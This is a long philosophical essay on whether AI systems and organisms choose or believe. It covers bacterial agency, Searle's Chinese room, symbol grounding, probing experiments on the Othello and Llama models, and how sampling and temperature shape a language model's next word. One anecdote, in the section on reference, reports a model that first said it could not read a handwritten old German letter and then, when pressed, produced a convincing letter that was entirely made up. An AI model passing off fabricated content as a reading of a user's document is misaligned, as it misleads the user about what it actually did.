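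They also point out that ChatGPT often fails to notice its mistakes until someone asks about them. This is a poor reason to rank it below a bacterium. Models trained to write out their reasoning often correct themselves halfway through, while *E. coli* will follow a chemical it can't eat. Bechtel and Bich note that the bacterium also responds to its internal energy level, which gives it some feedback about its condition. But the stronger part of the argument is that such a mistake can harm the bacterium, whether or not it notices.

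But life cannot be enough for choice in the strict sense. Jaeger says that natural agency requires no cognition or intention, so a bacterium can have it without beliefs. If life does separate agents from machines, that would show at most that living things meet one requirement for choosing that machines don't.

### Does it matter where a goal comes from?

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, would reject that requirement. On their view, a belief that it will rain is a state that comes from evidence such as a forecast and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads someone to take an umbrella. It doesn't matter to them whether the system also makes its own cells. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that language models easily count as agents on this approach, since they can infer that rain calls for an umbrella and could tell someone to bring one.

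They reply that such accounts can be too broad, because an action is more than an event. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown towards it by the wind is not. This is a good objection to anyone who counts every output as an action. It is less of a problem for functionalists, who can say that a belief and a desire caused the first movement but not the second.

Another reply is that organisms don't choose their most basic goals either. Natural selection shaped a bacterium's preference for sugar before the bacterium existed, much as training shapes a model before anyone uses it. People direct a model's training, but breeders also deliberately gave sheepdogs the desire to herd, and that desire is still the dog's own. So a goal's outside origin doesn't show that it belongs to someone else.

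Jaeger could answer that the sheepdog was already alive, and that breeders only modified an animal with its own goals. The review of anthropomorphism more cautiously calls current AI systems "agentic tools", which pursue specified goals with some autonomy while their objectives remain grounded in human design and use. This description fits a system that carries out assigned tasks, but it leaves open whether training could give a system goals beyond those tasks.

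Self-maintenance also seems a strange requirement for choice. If an AI system had to earn the rent for the computers it runs on or shut down for good, its existence would depend on what it did. But if it made no choices before it had to pay rent, it is hard to see why the bill would turn the same calculations into choices. Jaeger would probably say that the bill is not enough, because the system still doesn't manufacture its own parts. That reply limits choice to living things, but it makes the argument depend less on having something at stake and more on how the system is built.

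Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-production, and mentions simple simulated worlds in which patterns build copies of themselves. He doesn't count such simulations as alive because engineers deliberately separate software from hardware. A cell's genes help make the enzymes that read the genes, whereas a program doesn't build the chip that runs it. This difference is real, but a functionalist will still ask why it should affect whether a state is a belief.

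Barandiaran and Almendros themselves weaken the link with metabolism by allowing that a person's habits can form a self-sustaining network with its own norms, which explains why people care about things that do nothing for their survival, such as writing a good philosophy paper. If habits can give rise to norms, an artificial system might have such a network without being alive, though they do not think that today's language models do.

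### A space instead of a line

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, suggest that researchers stop looking for a single dividing line. They treat cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information. They compare the problem to defining life, where decades of work have produced no agreed definition but biologists have learned a good deal by placing many different systems along a few dimensions.

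They describe three such spaces, one for systems without neurons, one for systems with neurons and artificial agents, and one for people working with AI. The three axes of the space for systems without neurons represent the complexity of a system's spatial structure, computation and development. This space includes bacteria, slime moulds, lab-grown organs and "xenobots", which are small moving structures built from animal cells. Large parts of it are empty. Solé and colleagues think these gaps reflect what evolution happened to produce and what engineers have been able to build, rather than limits on what could exist.

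Placing systems in a space also allows for hybrids. A slime mould can find short routes between pieces of food in a maze, but Solé and colleagues say that the solution comes from how the mould grows within walls an experimenter built, not from an internal calculation. Asking whether the mould alone is a cognizer would leave out the role of the walls.

The positions are only relative, so they don't show how much more cognition a slime mould has than a bacterium. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) proposes a numerical score. It divides the effort a random search would need to reach a goal by the effort the organism needs, and takes the base-10 logarithm. An organism that needs a hundredth of the effort of a random search scores 2. In the paper's examples, which include amoebae moving towards a chemical and flatworms regrowing their heads, organisms did between about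 two hundred and 10<sup>21</sup> times better than chance, giving scores from 2.3 to 21. But a guided missile could also score well, even though someone else sets its target.

The choice of axes matters for the same reason. None of the three axes in the space for systems without neurons measures whether a system sustains itself or has anything like beliefs. If someone added axes for both, *E. coli* would score high on self-maintenance and very low on belief. A language model would score low on self-maintenance but, if functionalists are right, much higher than *E. coli* on belief. A functionalist could count the model as a chooser for its belief score alone, while Jaeger would require a high score on both.

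## The Chinese room: can symbol processing be about anything?

Giving a language model any score for belief assumes that running a program can give a system beliefs. John Searle denied this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear this story know the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could work this out too, because they stored information about what normally happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

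Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with a pile of Chinese writing. People give him two more piles, with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and for handing certain symbols back. Without telling him, they call the first pile a script, the second a story, the third questions, the symbols he returns answers, and the rules a program. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what any of them are about. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program. Searle argues that if following the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand it either.

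MIT's *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (2015), a set of excerpts from an article Searle published in 1990, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. Programs are formal, meaning that they deal with symbols only by their shapes.
2. Human minds have contents, so a thought about an election really is about the election.
3. Form by itself is not enough for content.

It follows that running a program is not enough to have a mind. The Chinese room supports the third premise, because the man has all the formal rules and still doesn't know what the symbols mean.

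Searle concludes only that the right program could not be enough to make a machine think. He says that brains are machines and that people might one day build other thinking machines by reproducing whatever physical causes produce thought in brains.

### The systems reply

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rule book and notes may understand Chinese. Searle answers by supposing that the man memorizes the rules and does all the work in his head. The man then contains the whole system but still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

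This answer assumes that the man must understand anything that some part of him understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes several objections to that assumption. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve difficult equations when we catch a cricket ball, even if we couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole imagines people asking the room "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers wouldn't describe Searle, whose height and breakfast play no part in producing them. Cole argues that if anyone understands Chinese, it is a second mind that the man's work creates, and that the man's ignorance is no evidence against it.

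Searle replies that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. He adds that, by the same reasoning, his stomach would understand too, since digestion can be described as information processing. The stomach is a poor comparison, because nobody has found a way to read digestion as sensible answers to questions. But he is right that the systems reply gives no independent evidence of understanding. It shows only that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't rule out understanding in the room.

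The room's scale may also make our intuitions about it unreliable. A language model with 100 billion connection strengths does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A man doing one operation per second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. It is hard to know what to expect of such a system by picturing someone with a rule book.

Searle thought his argument also worked against neural networks. He imagined a gym full of people who each do the job of one unit in the network, none of whom understands Chinese. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland reply that a brain understands English even though none of its neurons does. Searle allows that a big enough gym might have new mental features, but says they couldn't come from the computation, because one man could do the same computation step by step. This returns to the original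 disagreement about whether the man's ignorance of Chinese shows that the computation produces no understanding.

### The robot reply

Another reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to things in the world. Searle first points out that this gives up strong AI as he defined it, because it admits that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and sees only more symbols.

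Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of causal connection between the robot's symbols and the world, and that other kinds might still work. On externalist theories of meaning, a state can be about kiwis because of how it is connected to kiwis, even if nothing inside the system knows about the connection. Teleosemantics, on which a bacterium's compass could have a meaning, is one such theory. Searle rejects these theories and holds that a state with original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious. The dispute over the robot reply therefore depends on what content is, which the thought experiment can't resolve.

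Other critics question the first premise, because a running program is a physical process and not just a set of rules. David Chalmers parodies Searle by arguing that recipes are formal, that form is not enough for crumbliness, and that following a recipe therefore can't be enough to make a crumbly cake. Searle could reply that the parody supports his view, since nobody can make a cake by following the recipe with sand. The ingredients matter, whereas proponents of strong AI hold that a computer's material does not. Chalmers would say that minds, unlike cakes, depend on how their parts affect one another and not on what the parts are made of.

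### Harnad's dictionary

In *The symbol grounding problem*, Harnad (1990) turned Searle's objection into a problem that researchers might solve. Suppose you try to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each symbol leads to more symbols, and you never find out what any of them mean. A computer whose symbols are connected only to other symbols is in the same position. The symbol grounding problem is how a computer's symbols could have meaning of their own, and not just meaning to its users.

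In Harnad's solution, a system forms copies of what its sensors receive and learns which features distinguish one category from another, such as horses from other animals. It names these categories and can then combine the names. For example, a system that has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience could learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and recognize a zebra the first time it sees one.

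*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad criticized only traditional symbolic programs, whereas Searle also criticized neural networks. Harnad used neural networks in his own solution. But that solution connects symbols to sensors, which is close to the robot reply, so Searle's answer to that reply applies here too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harnad has since argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

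### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this kind of argument to language models. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) retells Bender and Koller's thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help against a bear, it can't give any useful advice. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning.

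Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a language model learns from much of what people have written, including a great deal about bears. So the impersonation need not fail. Bender and Koller could reply that good advice isn't enough, because they define meaning as a link between words and something outside language, usually what a speaker intends to communicate. But then their argument depends mostly on that definition, and the octopus's failure with the bear adds little support.

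A year later, Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", which join pieces of language according to probabilities without reference to meaning. Hayles answers that words also get meaning from their relations to other words, since otherwise there would be no dictionaries. The example doesn't help her much, because Harnad used a dictionary to argue the opposite, on the grounds that it is useful only to people who already know some of the words.

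Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill make a better case for Hayles's view. They argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. This is plausible for "prime number", which nobody can see or touch, but less so for "red". But text contains a surprising amount of information about colour. The textbook reports that Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained only on text arrange colour words in a way that resembles human colour perception.

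Hayles accepts that models have what she calls a "systemic fragility of reference". In one of her examples, a colleague's son uploaded a family letter handwritten in old German script. The model replied that it couldn't read it, but when he insisted, it produced a convincing letter that was entirely made up. The words were related to one another as they would be in a real letter, but they had nothing to do with the one he had uploaded.

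Many models now learn from images as well as text, and some can act. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback on its use of the word "delete", but this feedback mostly reaches the model as text. Learning from images doesn't guarantee a good grasp of simple words. Models that process images have struggled with "left of" and "under", and the textbook cites 2026 research in which many such problems persist. Searle would in any case treat images and feedback as more symbols for the man in the room.

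### Can a model inherit reference?

Most people who talk about the Andromeda galaxy have never seen it, but they can refer to it because they belong to a community that has used the name for it. Similarly, a student who thinks the mathematician Giuseppe Peano was French has a false belief about Peano, because the name in the student's textbook traces back to him through other people's use of it. In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that a language model trained on a community's texts might inherit reference in much the same way.

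It is hard to say what a user has to do to inherit a word. Saul Kripke, whose work in the 1970s made this account of names influential, thought that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If a model needs such an intention before its words can refer, we can't use the reference of its words to show that it has intentional states. But this requirement may be too strong even for ordinary speech, since people rarely think about a word's history.

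*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it, because they rely on connections between words and the world that people have already made by perceiving and acting. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) holds instead that a model's outputs are grounded if its words occur together in the right patterns and those patterns have the right causes. This view depends heavily on which causes count as right, since the words in a printed encyclopedia also occur in patterns partly caused by facts about the world, but the encyclopedia doesn't believe anything.

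Some of these arguments are about different kinds of grounding. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's distinction between referential grounding, which connects a representation to a thing in the world, and relational grounding, which relates it to other representations. Hayles's reply is about relational grounding, while Mandelkern and Linzen's is about reference. A model could have either kind of grounding without having beliefs.

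### A board inside a network

Researchers can also look for evidence inside a model. As a network processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from these activations, such as which squares of a board are occupied.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on sequences of moves in Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board and flip their opponent's discs. The model was never given the board or the rules, and its only task was to predict a legal next move. After training on millions of randomly generated games, it got this wrong about once in 10,000 predictions. The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 26 per cent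 when reading a network with random connection strengths, so the probe wasn't working out the board by itself.

A network can contain information that it never uses, so they also changed the activations to match a board with one disc flipped. If the model was using this information, it should now predict moves that were legal on the altered board. It did, averaging 0.12 errors when judged against that board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, which the model can't have memorized from its training games.

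These first probes were fairly complex, and simpler linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues found out why in 2023. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that the model represents discs as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. Once Nanda's team looked for that distinction, linear probes could read the board, and simple changes to the model's activations changed the moves it predicted.

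In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for something similar in Llama-2, a family of general language models. They gave the models the names of places and historical figures, then trained linear probes to predict from the models' activations where the places were and when the people had died. The probe's predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world that it had not seen. The probes did much worse on places within New York City. Most of this evidence comes from reading activations, so it is weaker evidence than the Othello experiments on whether a model uses the information.

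Later work limits how far these findings generalize. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on Manhattan taxi rides that predicted the next turn almost perfectly. But the models failed when the researchers introduced valid detours that drivers rarely take, and the street map implied by their predictions was full of impossible roads. In 2025 Vafa's team trained models that predicted the orbits of planets accurately but did not learn a law of gravity that carried over to new problems. In the same year, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb, each of which handles a particular pattern of numbers.

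The training data seems to explain some of this. An Othello model trained on random games passed Vafa and colleagues' tests for a consistent picture of the game, while one trained on human championship games failed. Random play covers far more of the possible positions than good play. A model trained on what people normally write may similarly have an accurate picture of some things and only shortcuts for others.

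These experiments are still good evidence against the claim that models contain only statistics about which words follow which, because a table of word frequencies would contain no representation of a board for researchers to edit. Hayles's claim that language models have a model of language but not of the world also needs qualification, since at least some models represent things that their texts are about.

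### Do models have beliefs?

Keeping track of a board isn't necessarily the same as believing something about it. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. They reject the argument that a model can't have beliefs because its training rewards only the prediction of text. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for surviving and reproducing, but keeping track of what was true helped them do so. It might also help a model predict text. For instance, keeping track of the correct answer helps to predict the last line of a worked sum. Researchers have to find out whether models keep track of what is true in general.

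Levinstein and Herrmann also tested two methods for finding such beliefs, and neither worked well. One method, from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, trained probes on the activations produced by true and false sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes did badly on simple negations. A probe that had learned to recognize truth should handle "Paris is not the capital of France" as well as "Paris is the capital of France".

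The other method, from Collin Burns and colleagues, works without sentences labeled true or false. It looks for a pattern in the activations that assigns opposite scores to a statement and its negation, as a measure of truth should. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes could meet this condition and still be poor at telling true statements from false ones. They argue that the problem is partly one of principle, because properties other than truth also meet the condition. If most people believe a statement, most people don't believe its negation, so the probe might have found what is widely believed instead of what the model believes.

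These failures don't show that the models had no beliefs, since the probes may have targeted the wrong thing. A more successful experiment used stories in which a character has a false belief. Van Duijn and colleagues report that Wentao Zhu and colleagues could read both the character's belief and the true situation from the activations of two small models. Steering the models, by changing their activations in the directions found with the probes, also changed how well they answered questions about beliefs. So these models appear to use representations of what someone believes. But a model may represent a character's belief without sharing it, as a novelist can.

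### Could any finding settle the matter?

Searle could accept all these results and still deny that a model has intrinsic intentionality. He argues that formal symbols can be interpreted in any number of ways. The man in the room could treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone watching through the window read them as stock market predictions. Searle could say that the board inside the Othello model is a board only because researchers interpret it as one. The experiments on geography seem to support him. When Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of a probe's training data, the probe often placed them in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. It apparently needed the researchers' training data to convert the model's map into latitude and longitude.

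But neuroscientists face the same problem with brains. They have to learn which patterns of a rat's neural activity go with which places before they can use that activity to work out where the rat is. That doesn't mean the rat's sense of place depends on their interpretation. So the need for a conversion can't show that the model's states lack content of their own.

Part of Searle's view is not open to evidence. In MIT's excerpts, he calls it a logical truth that uninterpreted symbols are not mental contents, and says there is no point in waiting for more research on the 0s and 1s. The Churchlands compare him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. Searle replies that physics explains light by its physical causes, but symbols considered only as symbols have no physical powers. If he is right, no probe could show that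 a program is enough for a mind.

An actual computer also has physical properties, and Searle says whether things other than brains could have intentionality is "an empirical question". He compares it to asking whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. But chemists can test for photosynthesis by measuring what it produces, and Searle offers no comparable test for intentionality. He says he would credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person, but only until he found out it was running a program.

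To show how strange this position can become, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing the cells in a person's brain one by one, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. The person would go on talking as before but, if Searle is right, would eventually stop meaning anything, and nobody could detect the change from what the person said or did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about evolution, since natural selection can't favour real understanding over a perfect imitation if the two never lead to different behaviour. This makes it harder to explain why we have intrinsic intentionality, though it doesn't refute Searle.

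Evidence could still matter indirectly, through a theory of how brain states come to be about things. If the best theory were that content depends on causal connections and on how a system uses its states, experiments like those on the Othello model would be directly relevant to whether machines have content. If it were that content requires consciousness, as Searle believed and Keshet's argument about language models also suggests, researchers would need evidence that a machine is conscious, and finding that it represents the board would not be enough.

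## One word from a language model: prediction, sampling and choice

A language model's internal states, whatever makes them about something, affect the world only through the tokens the model produces, one at a time. Suppose a bank uses a model to write to loan applicants, and a letter so far reads "After reviewing your application, we have decided to". The next word could be "refuse", "approve" or "defer". If it is "refuse", some people would say that the model predicted the word and others that it chose it. Neither description is obviously right.

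### Scores, temperature and the draw

The network turns the letter so far into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but we can pretend that there are only three, with scores of 2 for "refuse", 1 for "approve" and 0 for "defer". A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>i</sub>/T</sup> ÷ (e<sup>s<sub>1</sub>/T</sup> + e<sup>s<sub>2</sub>/T</sup> + e<sup>s<sub>3</sub>/T</sup>)

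Here s<sub>i</sub> is a token's score, e is about 2.718, and T is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the three tokens get e<sup>2</sup> ≈ 7.39, e<sup>1</sup> ≈ 2.72 and e<sup>0</sup> = 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, which widens the gaps between them, while a temperature of 2 halves the scores and narrows the gaps.

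| Token | Score | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | 2 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| approve | 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| defer | 0 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

To pick a word, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, numbers up to 0.67 give "refuse", numbers from there to 0.91 give "approve", and the rest give "defer". A draw of 0.70 therefore gives "approve" for the loan, but at a temperature of 0.5 the same draw gives "refuse".

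Developers often exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, nucleus sampling would drop "defer" and raise the other two probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27.

The software can also use greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score, so the word in the letter is "refuse" every time. This removes chance from the step, but the network's computation and its scores of 2, 1 and 0 are the same. *Six misconceptions about large language models* distinguishes the probabilities a model has learned from the samples people see, because the samples also depend on settings outside the model.

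Researchers can leave out the last step. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well models predict what people do in games such as bargaining over a sum of money. They gave each model the record of a game up to the point where a person had to accept or reject an offer, then read off the probabilities of the words "accept" and "reject" without having the model write anything. If "accept" had a probability of 0.3 and "reject" 0.5, they would count this as a 37.5 per cent forecast of acceptance.

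### What is there to predict?

In pre-training, a model predicts the next word of an existing text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the example "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The model receives "The quick brown fox", and training adjusts it to give "jumps" a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word, so it is about 2.3 if "jumps" had a probability of 0.1 and about 0.7 if it had 0.5. Like a weather forecast, the model's output can be judged against what it was predicting.

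Some products make predictions after training too. *Artificial and Post-Artificial Texts* (Bajohr, 2023) retells a story by the journalist John Seabrook, who was writing an email to his son with Google's Smart Compose switched on. Seabrook meant to write "I am pleased that", but when he reached the "p", the program suggested "proud of you". The suggestion unsettled him because it seemed more thoughtful than what he had in mind. But it was wrong as a prediction of what he was about to type.

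No person is about to type the next word of the bank's letter. The software will draw it using the model's probabilities, so the 0.67 for "refuse" sets the chance of that word, just as the layout of a roulette wheel sets the chance of red. If we treat the 0.67 as a prediction of what this letter will say, it therefore can't be wrong. For a model that has only had pre-training, we could also reasonably describe it as an estimate of how often a human writer would continue such a letter with "refuse".

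Sampling is also a poor way to guess the next word, though it makes sense as a way to write varied text. Suppose the three probabilities exactly matched how often human writers use each word. Someone who always guessed "refuse" would be right 67 per cent of the time, while someone who drew a guess from the probabilities would be right only about 51 per cent of the time (0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09²).

The word "prediction" fits even less well after further training, which rewards things other than accurate prediction. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) analyses a simplified version of this training, which raises the model's reward while keeping its probabilities close to the original ones. The usual solution adds a multiple of each token's reward to its score. If the people rating the bank's letters liked good news, "approve" might gain 2 points. The scores would become 2,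 3 and 0, and the probability of "approve" would rise from 0.24 to 0.71, even though the model had learned nothing new about how banks write.

Several experiments suggest that this happens in practice. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared models trained on human preferences with their base models, which had only been pre-trained. The preference-trained models were worse at predicting text in every collection tested, including records of chats with assistants. Extra training on that text didn't close the gap.

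The same seems to be true of predicting people's behaviour. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Base models generally predicted these responses better than versions trained to follow instructions, reason or process images. The differences were small on average but grew over successive generations of Qwen models.

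Shapira and colleagues found a larger difference in games with several rounds, where the base model predicted people's behaviour better in 213 of 235 comparisons. But in simple games that people played only once, models with further training did better by about four to one. In those games, both people's behaviour and these models' forecasts were closer to what game theory recommends. Further training therefore doesn't always make a model a worse predictor. It seems to move the probabilities towards answers that people approve of, which are sometimes also what people do.

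### "Just predicting the next word"

Bajohr describes a modern AI model as "nothing more than a complex statistical function" that predicts likely future states. For a language model, those states are text. On this view, a model can write coherent paragraphs only because it has learned which sentences tend to follow which. Bajohr adds in a footnote that matters are more complicated, and that models have what he calls "dumb meaning".

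Hayles replies to Bajohr that predicting a word takes correlation and inference as well as probability. Inference is her stronger point, since correlation is also a statistical notion. *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents an imagined transcript of an interview between a physics student and a professor. To predict well how the professor will answer the student's question, a system would need to know some physics.

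This is a good reason to think that prediction *can* require inference, but a model might also do fairly well by using shortcuts, as language models often do in arithmetic. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) makes the inference explicit by having a model write out its reasoning before it guesses the next token of a real text, and rewarding it only if the guess is right. As it reasons, the model can criticize and correct its own ideas. It is clearly predicting the next token, but it is hard to see what calling this "just" prediction would add.

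On a third view, "prediction" describes the task that shaped the model, not what the model does when it writes. Scott Alexander argues for this in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He compares training to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, though people don't think about reproduction when they solve a maths problem. He also relies on predictive coding, a theory that brains learn by constantly predicting their next sensory input. If this theory is right, prediction trained human brains too, but we don't conclude that people only predict.

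Alexander's best evidence is a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This requires tracking how long the line is and how much room is left. The researchers found that Claude represents the character count as a position on a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares lengths by rotating such curves. Claude's task was to predict a token, but it did so by counting and comparing, which supports Alexander's claim that we can't tell what goes on inside a model from its training task. The study doesn't show that this process is thought, since a mechanical typewriter also keeps track of where a line should end.

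In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that a thing can gain a new function when its makers change it to suit a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children started playing with it, its makers added colours and moulds, so it is now a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and have not changed the formula to make it lubricate better, so Grzankowski and colleagues say that displacing water is still its only function. They think language models are like Play-Doh, because developers both use them to answer questions and train them to answer better.

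They also imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that alone can't explain why only the first can correctly name good pitchers from the 1970s. This seems right, and it is a good objection to saying that a model "just" predicts tokens. But a heart has a function without wanting anything, so even if training gives a model the function of answering questions, the argument doesn't show that it wants to answer them.

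*Six misconceptions about large language models* accepts that current models are next-token predictors at the level of mechanism, but warns against treating this as a complete account of the systems built from them. In GeneGPT, software runs a language model's output as queries to genetics databases, so the tokens the model predicts retrieve data as well as continue a text. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

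Much of this further training uses reinforcement learning, where the terms are different. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes the text so far as a "state", the next token as an "action", and the model as a "policy" for taking actions. Engineers in different fields therefore call the same calculation a prediction or an action, and their choice of word doesn't prove whether the model acts or only predicts. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, calls a language model "a machine for continuing text". That seems a better description of what the model does with the bank's letter, and it leaves open whether the model chooses how the text continues.

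### Keshet's argument

Keshet argues that models do not choose, as part of a case against holding them morally responsible. We blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend, but we don't normally blame someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Keshet explains that deceiving someone expresses a commitment to a course of action, and the deceiver has to answer for it. Keshet's first premise is therefore that moral responsibility requires the ability to make commitments.

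The second premise is that making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what the promise commits them to, can tell whether they have kept it, and can own up to breaking it.

The third premise is that this kind of agency is a form of free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility. For Keshet, a person acts freely by weighing reasons and doing what they judge best, even if the action is predictable or determined.

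The fourth premise is that systems built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own. Keshet concludes that these systems can't be morally responsible for what they produce, and that responsibility lies with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, even without the one about free will. But responsibility requires more than choice does. A two-year-old who takes the red cup because she wants the red one has chosen it, although nobody would hold her morally responsible for much. She can choose without being able to justify or disown what she did. So a model might still choose even if it can't regard its actions as its own.

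Intrinsic intentionality matters more for choice, because a choice in the strict sense has to come from the agent's own beliefs and goals. Keshet argues that models lack it, relying mainly on Searle's argument about symbols and Harnad's about grounding, and adding the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's view that signs get their meaning from their differences from other signs. None of these arguments depends on sampling, so they would apply equally to a model that always picked the most probable token.

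Keshet also replies to several objections, including one based on Dennett's intentional stance. Keshet argues that treating a system as if it had beliefs helps us predict it but doesn't make the beliefs meaningful for the system. This is a fair point, since predicting behaviour successfully doesn't show what produced it. But Dennett denies that even people have this extra kind of meaning, so he would ask why a model needs it.

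Keshet's reply to functionalism is weaker. Keshet says that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists also care how internal states affect one another, so for them a chess program that searches ahead differs from a huge table that gives the same moves. To answer them, Keshet has to say that even the right internal organization would not be enough, which returns to Searle's argument.

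Compatibilists think free will is possible even if everything has a cause, as long as a person's actions respond to reasons in the right way. Keshet agrees but says models don't meet this condition, because statistical correlations rather than reasons govern what they produce. This reply depends on what models do, so researchers can test at least part of it.

### The computation before the draw

The claim in the title of Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* is hard to deny. Keshet writes that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". A poem generator that picks "forest" because a random number came out as 6 has not chosen the word. But a language model does a great deal of computation before the random draw, and the claim leaves open whether any of that computation is choice.

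Suppose a manager with one job to fill reads three applications, thinks the first is the best and the second nearly as good, and rejects the third. She gives the first applicant a 73 per cent chance and the second 27 per cent, then lets a computer draw the winner. The computer's draw isn't a choice, but the manager made choices when she rejected one applicant and set the odds for the others. So a process that ends in a random draw can include earlier choices. It needn't, though, because a table of word counts could supply the same odds for a next word without any choice being made.

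If the random draw were what prevented a model from choosing, greedy decoding would remove the obstacle. But it would be very strange if a developer could give a model the ability to choose, or take it away, by changing the temperature, a setting that applies only after the network has finished its computation.

The draw still matters because it, rather than anything the network computed, can determine which word is produced. List requires an agent's intentional states to make the difference to what it does. If a draw of 0.70 produces "approve", the random number made the difference between approval and refusal. The model will probably then explain why the application succeeded, since it continues from the text it has. Even if that explanation is good, it can't be what caused the word "approve".

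The larger the gap between the scores, the less control the draw takes away. With only two options, the lower-scoring word comes up about 27 per cent of the time if the gap is 1, and about once in 22,000 draws if the gap is 10. Li and colleagues found that when models trained on human preferences continued their own text, the most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. Many of the draws that do make a difference presumably change only the wording.

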